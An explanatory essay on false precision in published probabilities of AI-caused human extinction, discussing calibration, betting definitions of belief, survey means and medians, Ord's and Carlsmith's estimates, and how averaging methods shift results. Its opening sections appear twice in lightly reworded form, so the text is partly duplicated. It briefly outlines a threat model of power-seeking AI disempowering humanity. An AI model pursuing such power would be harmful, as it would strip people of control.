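# False precision in stated probabilities of human extinction from AI

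## What an exact-seeming probability claims

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence or judgement behind it supports. It has become a common complaint in the debate about artificial intelligence, where researchers, company executives and survey organisers put percentages on the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call such a percentage a p(doom), for "probability of doom". Some of these figures are rough and others look exact. Someone who says "The chance that AI ends humanity is 16.2 percent" implies that she can tell 16.2 from 16 and has some reason for preferring it, while someone who says "about one in ten" does not. The 16.2 percent figure is an average of survey answers, so perhaps nobody ever held it as an opinion. The dispute is over whether anybody could have a reason for such an exact figure,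 and over what an audience makes of a speaker who seems to have one.

The usual reason for stating these probabilities as numbers is that words are worse, since a number at least keeps its size when one person passes it to another. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this had become "a fair chance", and the invasion went ahead and failed.

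### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely a speaker states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth, so a number can be precise without being accurate, or accurate without being precise. *confidence confusion*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, opens with the stock scene in which an officer of the starship Enterprise warns the captain that the probability of survival is "only 2.234%", although the ship survives nine times out of ten. The officer's figure has four significant digits but is too low by a factor of about forty, while "we'll probably make it" would have been vague but correct.

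Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, describe a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One gives 2.1 percent and the other 5.05399 percent. The two figures cannot both be close to the truth, and the five decimal places are no reason to prefer the second.

Probabilities are judged by their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. In Spiegelhalter's example, a forecaster can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the true probability of rain. She can observe only whether it rains, so a single forecast of 70 percent can't be checked in the same way. She can, however, count how often it rained across all the days on which she said 70 percent. She is well calibrated if it rained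 on about 70 in every hundred of them and her other percentages match the observed frequencies about as closely.

Calibration is not the only measure of a good forecast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Another who says 60 percent before every wet day and 20 percent before every dry one is poorly calibrated, yet her number is closer to the truth every day. For human extinction, even calibration can't be checked directly, because there are no past cases to count. We can only check a forecaster's record on other questions, and whether that skill carries over to extinction is open to argument.

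A number is falsely precise when its digits imply more accuracy than the evidence behind it supports. Arithmetic alone can produce false precision. The linguist Krifka reproduces an American road sign that gives the distance to Eagle Pass as 7 miles and, underneath, as 11.265 km. If "7 miles" covers anything from six and a half to seven and a half, Eagle Pass is between about 10.5 and 12 kilometres away. The last three digits come from the conversion factor, not from a measurement of the road.

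A number can also be falsely precise in a subtler way, even when every digit is correct. The statistician Gelman (2016), in *whats the meaning of this uncertainty interval*, imagines a bathroom scale as precise as those used for diamonds. It reads 62.3410 kg, with an uncertainty of 0.004 kg. The reading is fine as a record of that moment, but your weight changes after lunch, and hardly anyone who asks what you weigh is asking about that moment. Gelman was criticizing a study that reported an acceptance rate of 78.6 percent, with an interval from 78.45 to 78.87, for some two million software contributions. Asked how he would present the result, he first suggested 79 percent, then decided he would prefer a graph comparing the figure with others.

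The same reasoning applies to a survey average of p(doom). The answers may average exactly 16.2 percent, but the reader wants to know about the danger, and the average is at best a proxy for that. Averaging cancels random errors, as one of Gelman's readers observed about a million weighings on a bad scale, but it doesn't remove an error that all the respondents share.

### What "20 percent" means for something that can happen once

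Nearly everyone in this debate, at least tacitly, treats a "20 percent" chance of human extinction from AI as a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person believes that the event will occur. It cannot mean that extinction happens in a fifth of cases, because AI could cause human extinction only once. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the older example of the first heart-transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70 percent when there had been no previous operations to count.

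The classic way to give such a number a definite meaning is through betting, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Your probability for the event is 20 percent if £20 is the price at which you would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. At that price, a buyer who believes 20 percent expects to break even, because a one-fifth chance of gaining £80 balances a four-fifths chance of losing £20. In general, as the philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson define it, your degree of belief is the price of a bet you regard as fair, divided by the prize.

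The betting definition also constrains the numbers. Suppose someone prices a £100 ticket on candidate A winning an election at £10, a ticket on candidate B at £5, and a ticket on "A or B" at only £12. An opponent can sell him the two single tickets for £15 and buy the joint one from him for £12. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel and the opponent keeps £3. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and it is usually taken to show that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. They must also answer to experience in some way. Spiegelhalter, who holds that true probabilities hardly ever exist outside quantum physics, adds that this does not entitle him to be 99.9 percent certain that he can fly off his roof.

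Bets are a poor way to measure someone's probability of human extinction, because the winnings would be worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The encyclopedia's notes add that a bet on an event strictly measures your probability that the event will happen *and* that somebody will verify it and pay you. Nobody could do that after human extinction, so the combined probability is zero however likely you think extinction is. The standard repair is to ask what price you would regard as fair, whether or not you would take the bet. This preserves the meaning of "20 percent", but the figure then depends on introspection rather than on what people do with their money.

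The betting definition treats a person's probability as the single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet, and it is doubtful that people have prices precise enough to justify decimals. On a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, the difference between 16 percent and 16.2 percent is 20 pence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a prize divisible into only a hundred parts cannot distinguish a contradiction from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.4 percent. Dividing the prize more finely fixes that, but a person's hesitation is harder to fix. Someone might gladly buy the ticket at £5, refuse to sell it below £30, and have no settled view about prices in between. The encyclopedia acknowledges that there may be no single price at which they would do both. Someone who states 16.2 percent as their own opinion is claiming that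 their buying and selling prices match to within a few pence.

### The margin that goes unstated

Scientists have a rule that a number given without an uncertainty is accurate to within half a unit of its last digit. In *naked numbers*, a set of notes on recovering unreported uncertainty, the example is 12.3, which stands for anything between 12.25 and 12.35. By the same rule, 16.2 percent means anything between 16.15 and 16.25 percent. In ordinary conversation, people read numbers more loosely, taking "30 percent" to mean roughly 25 to 35 percent and "31.5 percent" to mean roughly 31 to 32 percent. The lecture notes *Failed attempts to introduce the metric system* give a count the same ten-unit range as "30 percent", with "forty people" at a workshop meaning between 35 and 45 when read as an approximation.

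The LessWrong post gives a small example of this problem. The author wanted to estimate the probability that a random workshop participant could name seven dinosaurs, and guessed that there was a 95 percent chance of an ordinary situation, with a 30 percent success rate, and a 5 percent chance of something odd, with a 60 percent success rate. Together these give 31.5 percent. The author bid 30 because 31.5 sounded too confident, but was still willing to buy at anything under 31 and sell at anything over 32. Bidding 30 conveyed the author's doubt better than 31.5 would have, but reported the best guess less accurately.

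Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* begins with a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it comical, though a sign saying 100 metres would pass without notice. Krifka argues that listeners infer a number's margin from what else the speaker could have said. If a speaker who says "thirty-eight" had meant an approximate value, she would have said "forty", which is shorter, so listeners conclude that she means 38. "Forty" can be exact or approximate, but the approximate reading covers more possible values and so, other things being equal, is the safer interpretation. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. When a speaker says 16.2 percent instead of "16", "15" or "about one in six", listeners will suppose that she had a reason.

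Researchers disagree about whether listeners actually follow the part of this reasoning that concerns round numbers. In the user studies reported in *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013), readers took round numbers without a hedge as approximations and non-round ones as exact. Adding a hedge such as "about" did not change how they read round numbers, but it moved them towards reading non-round numbers as approximate.

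Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, find by contrast that people interpret round numbers as exact, even though they allow speakers to round. They first told 420 American English speakers, for instance, that John says there are 30 marbles in a bowl when there are 33. Participants were more likely to call this a reasonable description than the same error with "32". But in further experiments, when asked what the speaker meant or whether the sentence was true, participants overwhelmingly took 30 to mean exactly 30. On this view, "about one in ten" is approximate because of the word "about", and "ten percent" alone would not imply a margin.

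The experiments used counts of marbles and books, with no context given. Unlike marbles, a p(doom) can't be counted, so listeners might interpret a round percentage more loosely, and the experiments do not settle whether they do. The 25-to-35 reading of "30 percent" is therefore safer as a rule about what one may fairly hold a speaker to than as a description of what an audience hears. The dispute hardly matters for 16.2, since both sides expect listeners to take a non-round number as exact when it is stated without a qualifier.

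The margin also doesn't show how much evidence a speaker has. The LessWrong post describes two astronauts reporting on a strange coin. Albert tosses it a thousand times, gets 531 heads and reports 50 percent. Betty crash-lands hundreds of miles away and never sees the coin, but she could also report 50 percent because she has no reason to favour either side.

### Three complaints about one number

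Someone who objects to a stated p(doom) may mean that the number is too precise, that it has no basis, or that it is wrong. People often confuse these objections, commonly by saying "you made that up", but each needs a different reply.

A stated number can be too precise, baseless or wrong, and guessing the temperature of a room shows the difference. The essay *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes a writer who is unsure whether the room is at 21, 22 or 23 degrees, but pretty sure that it is not at 25 and very sure that it is not at 15. If he says 21.84 degrees, the number is too precise, and rounding it to "about 22" fixes the problem. If he gives the temperature of a locked room in a city he has never heard of, the number has no basis, and rounding 20.37 to "about 20" doesn't give it one. If he says 15 while sitting in a room at 22, he is wrong no matter how many digits he gives.

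A probability can have many decimal places without being falsely precise. If a coin is fair, the chance of eight heads in a row is 0.390625 percent, and all six decimals are justified. A baseless guess can also be right by luck.

The hardest charge to prove against a stated probability of extinction is that it is wrong. A forecast of 10 percent allows for either outcome, so the outcome alone could not refute it, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to check. A critic has to show instead that the number conflicts with the speaker's other beliefs, that the speaker ignored evidence, or that the speaker has a poor record on other forecasts. Whether p(doom) figures have any basis is a larger question. Changing 16.2 percent to "about 15" doesn't address it, because rounding only answers an objection to the decimals.

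### Competence and honesty

A listener who finds a speaker credible believes that she knows what she is talking about (competence) and that she is saying what she really thinks, including how unsure she is (honesty).

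## What an exact-seeming probability claims

False precision means stating a number more finely than the evidence or judgement behind it supports. It has become a common complaint in the debate about artificial intelligence, where researchers, company executives and survey organisers give percentages for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call such a percentage a p(doom), for "probability of doom". A speaker who says "The chance that AI ends humanity is 16.2 percent", rather than "about one in ten", implies that she can tell 16.2 from 16 and has some reason for preferring it. The 16.2 percent figure is an average of survey answers, so perhaps nobody ever held it as an opinion. People disagree about whether anybody could have a reason for such precision, and about what an audience makes of a speaker who seems to have one.

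People usually justify putting a number on the probability of extinction by arguing that words are worse, since a number at least stays the same when it passes from one person to the next. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance", and the invasion went ahead and failed.

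### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely a speaker states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. Either can occur without the other. *confidence confusion*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, opens with the stock scene in which an officer of the starship Enterprise warns the captain that the probability of survival is "only 2.234%", although the ship survives nine times out of ten. The officer's figure has four significant digits but is too low by a factor of about forty. "We'll probably make it" would have been less precise but more accurate.

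Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, describe a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites and gets 2.1 percent from one and 5.05399 percent from the other. The two figures cannot both be close to the truth, and the five decimal places don't help her choose between them.

The accuracy of stated probabilities has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70 percent has nothing to match. Spiegelhalter's example in Scientific American is rain. A forecaster can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer, but instruments can only show whether it rained, not the true probability of rain. She can, however, take all the days on which she said 70 percent and count how many had rain. If about 70 percent of them did, and her other percentages match the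 results as closely, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often such events occur.

Some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure of a forecaster, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another who says 60 percent before every wet day and 20 percent before every dry one is poorly calibrated, yet her number is closer to the truth every day. Forecasts of human extinction have a more basic problem, because there are no past human extinctions to check them against. The most anyone can do is check how a forecaster has done on other questions, and then argue about whether that skill carries over.

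A number is falsely precise when it has more digits than the evidence behind it supports. Arithmetic alone can produce false precision. The linguist Krifka reproduces an American road sign that gives the distance to Eagle Pass as 7 miles and, underneath, as 11.265 km. If "7 miles" covers anything from 6.5 to 7.5 miles, the distance is between about 10.5 and 12 km. The last three digits on the sign come only from the conversion factor.

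A number can be falsely precise even when every digit is correct. The statistician Gelman (2016), in *whats the meaning of this uncertainty interval*, imagines a bathroom scale precise enough to weigh diamonds. It reads 62.3410 kg, with an uncertainty of 0.004 kg. The reading is fine as a record of that moment, but your weight changes after lunch, and hardly anyone who asks what you weigh is asking about that moment. He was criticizing a study of about two million proposed changes to software projects, which reported an acceptance rate of 78.6 percent with an interval from 78.45 to 78.87. Asked how he would present the result, he first suggested 79 percent, then decided he would prefer a graph comparing the figure with others.

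The same point applies to a survey average of p(doom). The average answer may be exactly 16.2, but it is at best a proxy for the danger, which is what the reader wanted to know about. Averaging cancels random errors, as one of Gelman's readers observed about a million weighings on a bad scale, but it doesn't remove an error that all the respondents share.

### What "20 percent" means for something that can happen once

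A "20 percent" chance that AI will cause human extinction is most naturally read as a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person believes that the event will occur. It cannot mean that AI causes extinction in a fifth of cases, because extinction can happen only once. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the older example of the first heart-transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70 percent when there were no earlier operations to count.

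The classic account of what such a number means is based on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) draws it from the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at £20, your probability for the event is 20 percent. A buyer with this probability expects to break even at that price, because a one-fifth chance of gaining £80 balances a four-fifths chance of losing £20. In general, as the philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson define it, your degree of belief is the price of a bet you regard as fair, divided by the prize.

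The betting definition also constrains the numbers. Suppose someone prices a £100 ticket on candidate A winning an election at £10, a ticket on candidate B at £5, and a ticket on "A or B" at £12. An opponent can sell him the two single tickets for £15 and buy the joint one from him for £12. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel and the opponent keeps £3. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they usually conclude that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Those beliefs should also reflect experience in some way. Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American that true probabilities hardly ever exist outside quantum physics, but he adds that this does not entitle him to be 99.9 percent certain that he can fly off his roof.

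Extinction is a very poor subject for a bet, because the winner could not spend the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that a bet on an event strictly measures your probability that the event will happen *and* that somebody will verify it and pay you. With human extinction, the chance of payment is zero, whatever you believe about the danger. The standard fix is to ask what price you would regard as fair, whether or not you would take the bet. This preserves the meaning of "20 percent", but the number then depends on people's introspection rather than on how they are seen to bet.

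It is doubtful that people's betting prices are exact to a tenth of a percent. On a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, the difference between 16 percent and 16.2 percent is 20 pence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a prize divisible into only a hundred parts cannot separate a contradiction from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.4 percent. Dividing the prize more finely solves that problem, but a person's indecision is harder to fix. Someone might buy the ticket at £5, refuse to sell it below £30, and have no settled view about prices in between. The betting definition assumes a single price at which buying and selling meet, and there may be no such price. Someone who states 16.2 percent as their own opinion is claiming that their buying and selling prices meet to within a few pence.

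### The margin that goes unstated

Scientists have a rule that a number given without an uncertainty is accurate to within half a unit of its last digit. In *naked numbers*, a set of notes on recovering unreported uncertainty, 12.3 stands for anything between 12.25 and 12.35. By that rule, 16.2 percent covers 16.15 to 16.25 percent. People read numbers more loosely in ordinary talk, and on the usual account they take "30 percent" to mean roughly 25 to 35 percent and "31.5 percent" to mean roughly 31 to 32 percent. In the lecture notes *Failed attempts to introduce the metric system*, the approximate reading of "forty people" at a workshop is between 35 and 45, a range as wide as the one for "30 percent."

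In *confidence confusion*, the author estimated the probability that a random workshop participant could name seven dinosaurs. The author guessed a 95 percent chance of ordinary circumstances, with a 30 percent success rate, and a 5 percent chance of something odd, with a 60 percent success rate, which together give 31.5 percent. The author then bid 30 because 31.5 sounded too confident, but was still willing to buy at anything under 31 and sell at anything over 32. Rounding to 30 conveyed the author's doubt better but reported the best guess less accurately.

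Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, explains that listeners judge how exactly a number is meant by considering what else the speaker could have said. The paper begins with a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it comical, though they would find nothing odd about a sign saying 100 metres. Similarly, a listener who hears "thirty-eight" takes it to mean exactly 38, because a speaker who meant "somewhere around there" would have said "forty", which is shorter and would have served as well. "Forty" can be exact or approximate, but the approximate reading covers more possible values, so it is the safer bet, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, listeners will suppose that a speaker who says 16.2 percent had a reason for not saying "16", "15" or "about one in six".

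Researchers disagree about whether listeners actually reason this way about round numbers. In the user studies reported in *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013), readers took round numbers without a hedge as approximate and non-round ones as exact. Adding a hedge such as "about" moved readers towards an approximate reading of non-round numbers but did not change how they read round ones.

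Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, instead find that people interpret round numbers as exact. In their first experiment, with 420 American English speakers, some participants read, for example, that John said there were 30 marbles in a bowl when there were 33. They called his description reasonable more often than participants who read that he said 32 when there were 35. So people do allow a speaker to round, but when further experiments tested what participants took the sentence to mean, they overwhelmingly took 30 to mean exactly 30. On this view, "about one in ten" conveys a margin because of the word "about", and "ten percent" alone would not convey one.

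The experiments used counts of marbles and books, without any context. Listeners might interpret a round percentage more loosely when it is a p(doom), which nobody can check by counting, but the experiments do not settle whether they do. The 25-to-35 reading of "30 percent" is therefore safer as a rule for what a speaker can fairly be held to than as a description of how an audience understands the figure. The disagreement hardly matters for 16.2, since both sides expect listeners to take a bare non-round number as exact.

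The margin also doesn't show how much evidence a speaker has. *confidence confusion* describes two astronauts reporting on a strange coin. Albert tosses it a thousand times, gets 531 heads and reports 50 percent. Betty crash-lands hundreds of miles away and never sees the coin, but she could also report 50 percent because she has no reason to favour either side.

### Three complaints about one number

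Someone who objects to a stated p(doom) may mean that the number is too precise, that it has no basis, or that it is wrong. These objections call for different replies, but people often lump them together as "you made that up".

A stated number can be too precise, have no basis, or be wrong, and guessing the temperature of a room shows the difference. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes being unsure whether a room is at 21, 22 or 23 degrees, but pretty sure that it is not at 25 and very sure that it is not at 15. If someone in that position announces 21.84 degrees, the number is too precise, and saying "about 22" fixes this. If he announces the temperature of a locked room in a city he has never heard of, the number has no basis, and rounding doesn't help, because "about 20" is as baseless as 20.37. If he says 15 while sitting in a room at 22, the number is wrong, regardless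 of its precision.

A probability stated to many decimal places can be justified. If a coin is fair, the chance of eight heads in a row is exactly 0.390625 percent. A guess with no basis can also be right by luck.

The hardest charge to prove against a stated probability of extinction is that it is wrong. A forecast of 10 percent is compatible with either outcome, so the outcome alone could never refute it, and nobody would be left to assess the forecast after an extinction. A critic has to show instead that the number conflicts with the speaker's other beliefs, that it ignores evidence, or that the speaker has a poor record on other forecasts. Whether p(doom) figures have any basis is a larger question, and changing 16.2 to "about 15" does not settle it, because rounding only answers an objection to the decimals.

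### Competence and honesty

A listener who finds a speaker credible has judged her to be competent, meaning that she knows what she is talking about, and honest, meaning that she says what she really thinks, including how unsure she is.

According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, giving a number suggests that an estimate is based on measurement and calculation, and so that the speaker is an expert. The article also describes the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten's "congruence principle", which holds that the precision of an estimate should reflect the uncertainty of the outcome. Under this principle, a speaker who gives a point prediction for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible.

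A listener's judgements of a speaker's expertise and candour need not move together. The heart surgeon's patient might have heard "70 percent" and thought that the surgeon was competent but was presenting a hope as an estimate. A listener may assume that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 16.2 percent has a model and a method, and for that reason suspect her of hiding how shaky they are. Someone who says "between 5 and 30, and I wouldn't defend either end" may seem candid but not especially well informed.

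Many measurements of credibility cannot separate doubt about a number from doubt about the people presenting it. Witteman and colleagues showed 3,422 American adults a made-up estimate of their own lifetime risk of kidney cancer, always near 2 percent and given to between zero and three decimal places. Whole numbers did slightly better, with 7 to 10 percent more participants rating them highly believable. But the question was "How believable is this number?", so participants who gave lower ratings might have doubted that a short questionnaire could determine their risk to three decimal places, or suspected the people behind the website of trying to impress them.

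## Where the exact figures come from

People mostly guess at the chance of extinction from AI in round numbers. Decimals appear later, when somebody averages the guesses, multiplies them together or turns a fraction into a percentage. The arithmetic is usually correct, but the result can't be more exact than the guesses behind it.

### The average of 1,321 answers

The 16.2 percent comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year, and asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2 percent and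 a median (the middle answer when ranked by size) of 5 percent.

The mean and median of the same answers can be far apart. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 65 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, though none of the ten gave a decimal or any number between 10 and 20. The two highest answers contribute 115 of the 162 points in the total. If the most worried researcher had said 66 instead of 65, the mean would be 16.3, and if she had said 95, it would be 19.2, with the median still at 5.

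The real answers were about as scattered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent. Their standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points. Dividing that by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a different 1,321 researchers from the same pool could easily have averaged 15.5 or 17. The ".2" is therefore too precise even as a statement about what AI researchers think. The standard error covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the possibility that the 15 percent of people contacted who took the survey differ from those who didn't.

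Changing the wording of the question shifted the average by more than chance would explain. A second group of 661 researchers gave a mean probability of 19.4 percent that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. A third group of 655 answered the original question with a limit of 100 years and averaged 14.4 percent.

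In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked nearly everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among several kinds of long-run outcome. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, received 9 percent on average. A writer could thus report AI researchers' mean p(doom) in 2023 as 9, 14.4, 16.2 or 19.4 percent. Grace and colleagues found that wording also shifted the dates by which researchers expected AI to reach human level, and they count such effects as evidence that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide.

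An average can have decimals even when respondents could only choose a range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that put a version of the 2023 question to the audience at Soares's Harvard talk about his book on AI and extinction. People ticked one of seven boxes, such as "5–20%" or "40–60%", and the researchers averaged the midpoints. A tick at "5–20%" counted as 12.5 percent, and a tick at "Under 5%" counted as 2.5 percent, even if the person had one in a million in mind. The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk averaged 50.5 percent before it and 56.9 percent afterwards. One person moving from one of the middle boxes to the next would change the average by 0.2 points.

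The 2023 figures are now out of date. AI Impacts published a new edition of the survey in September 2026, based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio, the mean answer to the general question was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. Pooling three wordings of the question gave 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2 percent. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the mean as 18 percent, and dropping the decimal loses no useful information.

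The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the two editions, but opinion may have changed much less. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given a probability of 10 percent or more, and in the new edition 51 percent did. If few people choose 6, 7, 8 or 9, the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small group near the middle changes its answer. The median is also a poor guide to the rest of the answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the 25th and 75th percentiles of the newer survey were 1 percent and 25 percent, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with a field that disagrees this much.

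### One in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. That is 16.7%, close to the survey's 16.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Ord's covers every source of danger he considered, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. It also covers more than extinction, because he counts anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at one in ten.

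Converting "one in six" to 16.7 percent makes the estimate look more precise, just as converting 7 miles to 11.265 km does on a road sign. The nearest alternatives to "one in six" are "one in five" (20 percent) and "one in seven" (about 14 percent), while the nearest to "16.7 percent" are 16.6 and 16.8 percent. To a listener, the margin of error therefore seems to shrink from a few percentage points to a tenth of a point.

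Ord had been careful to prevent this reading. He wrote beside his table of estimates that readers should take them as having the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. On that basis, one in ten for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 percent, and one in six for the total means anything from about 6 to 50 percent. He also warned that the separate risks, which sum to about 19 percent, don't quite add up to the total, partly because making them do so would have created a false feeling of precision.

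### Multiplying six guesses

Some estimates come from breaking the catastrophe into steps. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

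The table gives his six probabilities, with the result of lowering or raising every one of them by five points.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure | Five points lower | Five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 35% | 45% |
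| Some of the flawed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **3.0%** | **8.4%** |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities is correct because each one assumes that the steps before it have happened. The exact product is 5.1376 percent, but he wisely reported about 5 percent. Most people couldn't notice a difference smaller than about five points in their own opinions, yet lowering every step by five points gives 3.0 percent, and raising every step by five gives 8.4 percent. Changing only the third step, from 40 to 45 percent, raises the product to 5.8 percent.

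One person made all six guesses, and someone who is too optimistic about AI at one step may well be too optimistic at the others. The errors would then compound, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. Long chains also tend to produce low final probabilities if the author is reluctant to write down anything close to 100 percent. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90 percent chance ends up at 53 percent.

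In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, which is above the range in the table. Adding five percentage points to every step would not raise it that far.

### 1.6 percent or 9.65 percent

Even with the guesses fixed, the result can depend on which kind of average the author takes. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay entered for a 2022 prize, used a survey in which other people gave their own probabilities for each of Carlsmith's six steps. A computer picked one answer at random for each step and multiplied the six to make a synthetic forecast, then repeated this many times. About a third of the forecasts gave a risk of catastrophe below 1 percent, and about one in thirteen gave a risk above 35 percent. The essay summarized them all as 1.6 percent. An ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65 percent, six times as high.

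The lower figure is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. To average two forecasts this way, you multiply their odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1 percent and 49 percent, the ordinary average is 25 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9 percent.

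The gap between the two averages widens if one forecast is very low. If the 1 percent forecast were 0.01 percent instead, the ordinary average would fall only from 25 percent to 24.5, but the geometric average would fall from 9 percent to about 1. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric average zero whatever the other forecasts are, as it would for the ten researchers in the made-up survey.

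Many people who combine forecasts use the geometric mean of odds as their default when the forecasters seem equally well informed, and they have a sensible reason. If one forecaster says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, it is natural to put the halfway point around 1 in 100, which is roughly what the geometric mean gives. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20, and it would be almost the same if the second forecaster had said zero.

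The objection is that nobody should bet using the resulting probability. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two urns you draw from. One urn has 1 red ball in a hundred and the other has 49. Your chance of drawing red is 25 percent, the ordinary average. A bet that wins you £80 on red and loses you £20 otherwise is worth taking, because it earns £5 on average. Somebody who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9 percent, would expect to lose £11 on average and turn the bet down.

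Whether the objection works against the essay depends on what the synthetic forecasts are. There is a case for 1.6 percent if they are like the opinions of separate experts, but the number to bet on is 9.65 percent if they are like the urns, a list of ways the world might be. They are a bit of both, since they were built from people's opinions but no person held the combined forecasts. If a subjective probability means the price of a fair bet, though, the objection seems right, and the essay's headline figure is much too low.

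The essay put little weight on either average. It mainly argued that a single number hides the shape of the distribution, and it compared acting on the mean to buying trousers with 1.97 legs, the average number of legs people have. Still, many readers will remember the 1.6, and they cannot tell from a figure given to one decimal place that another defensible method would have produced a number six times as large.

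### Strings of nines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, has given the most exact-looking figures, ranging from 99.9 percent to 99.999999 percent. These differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the first leaves humanity a one in a thousand chance of survival and the second one in a hundred million.

Yampolskiy's figures come from an argument that superintelligent AI is impossible to control. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared controlling it to building a perpetual motion machine. He said people would need a "perpetual safety machine", a system that never fails, however long it runs and however capable the AI becomes. If a single failure is fatal and the chance of one never goes away, disaster will eventually happen.

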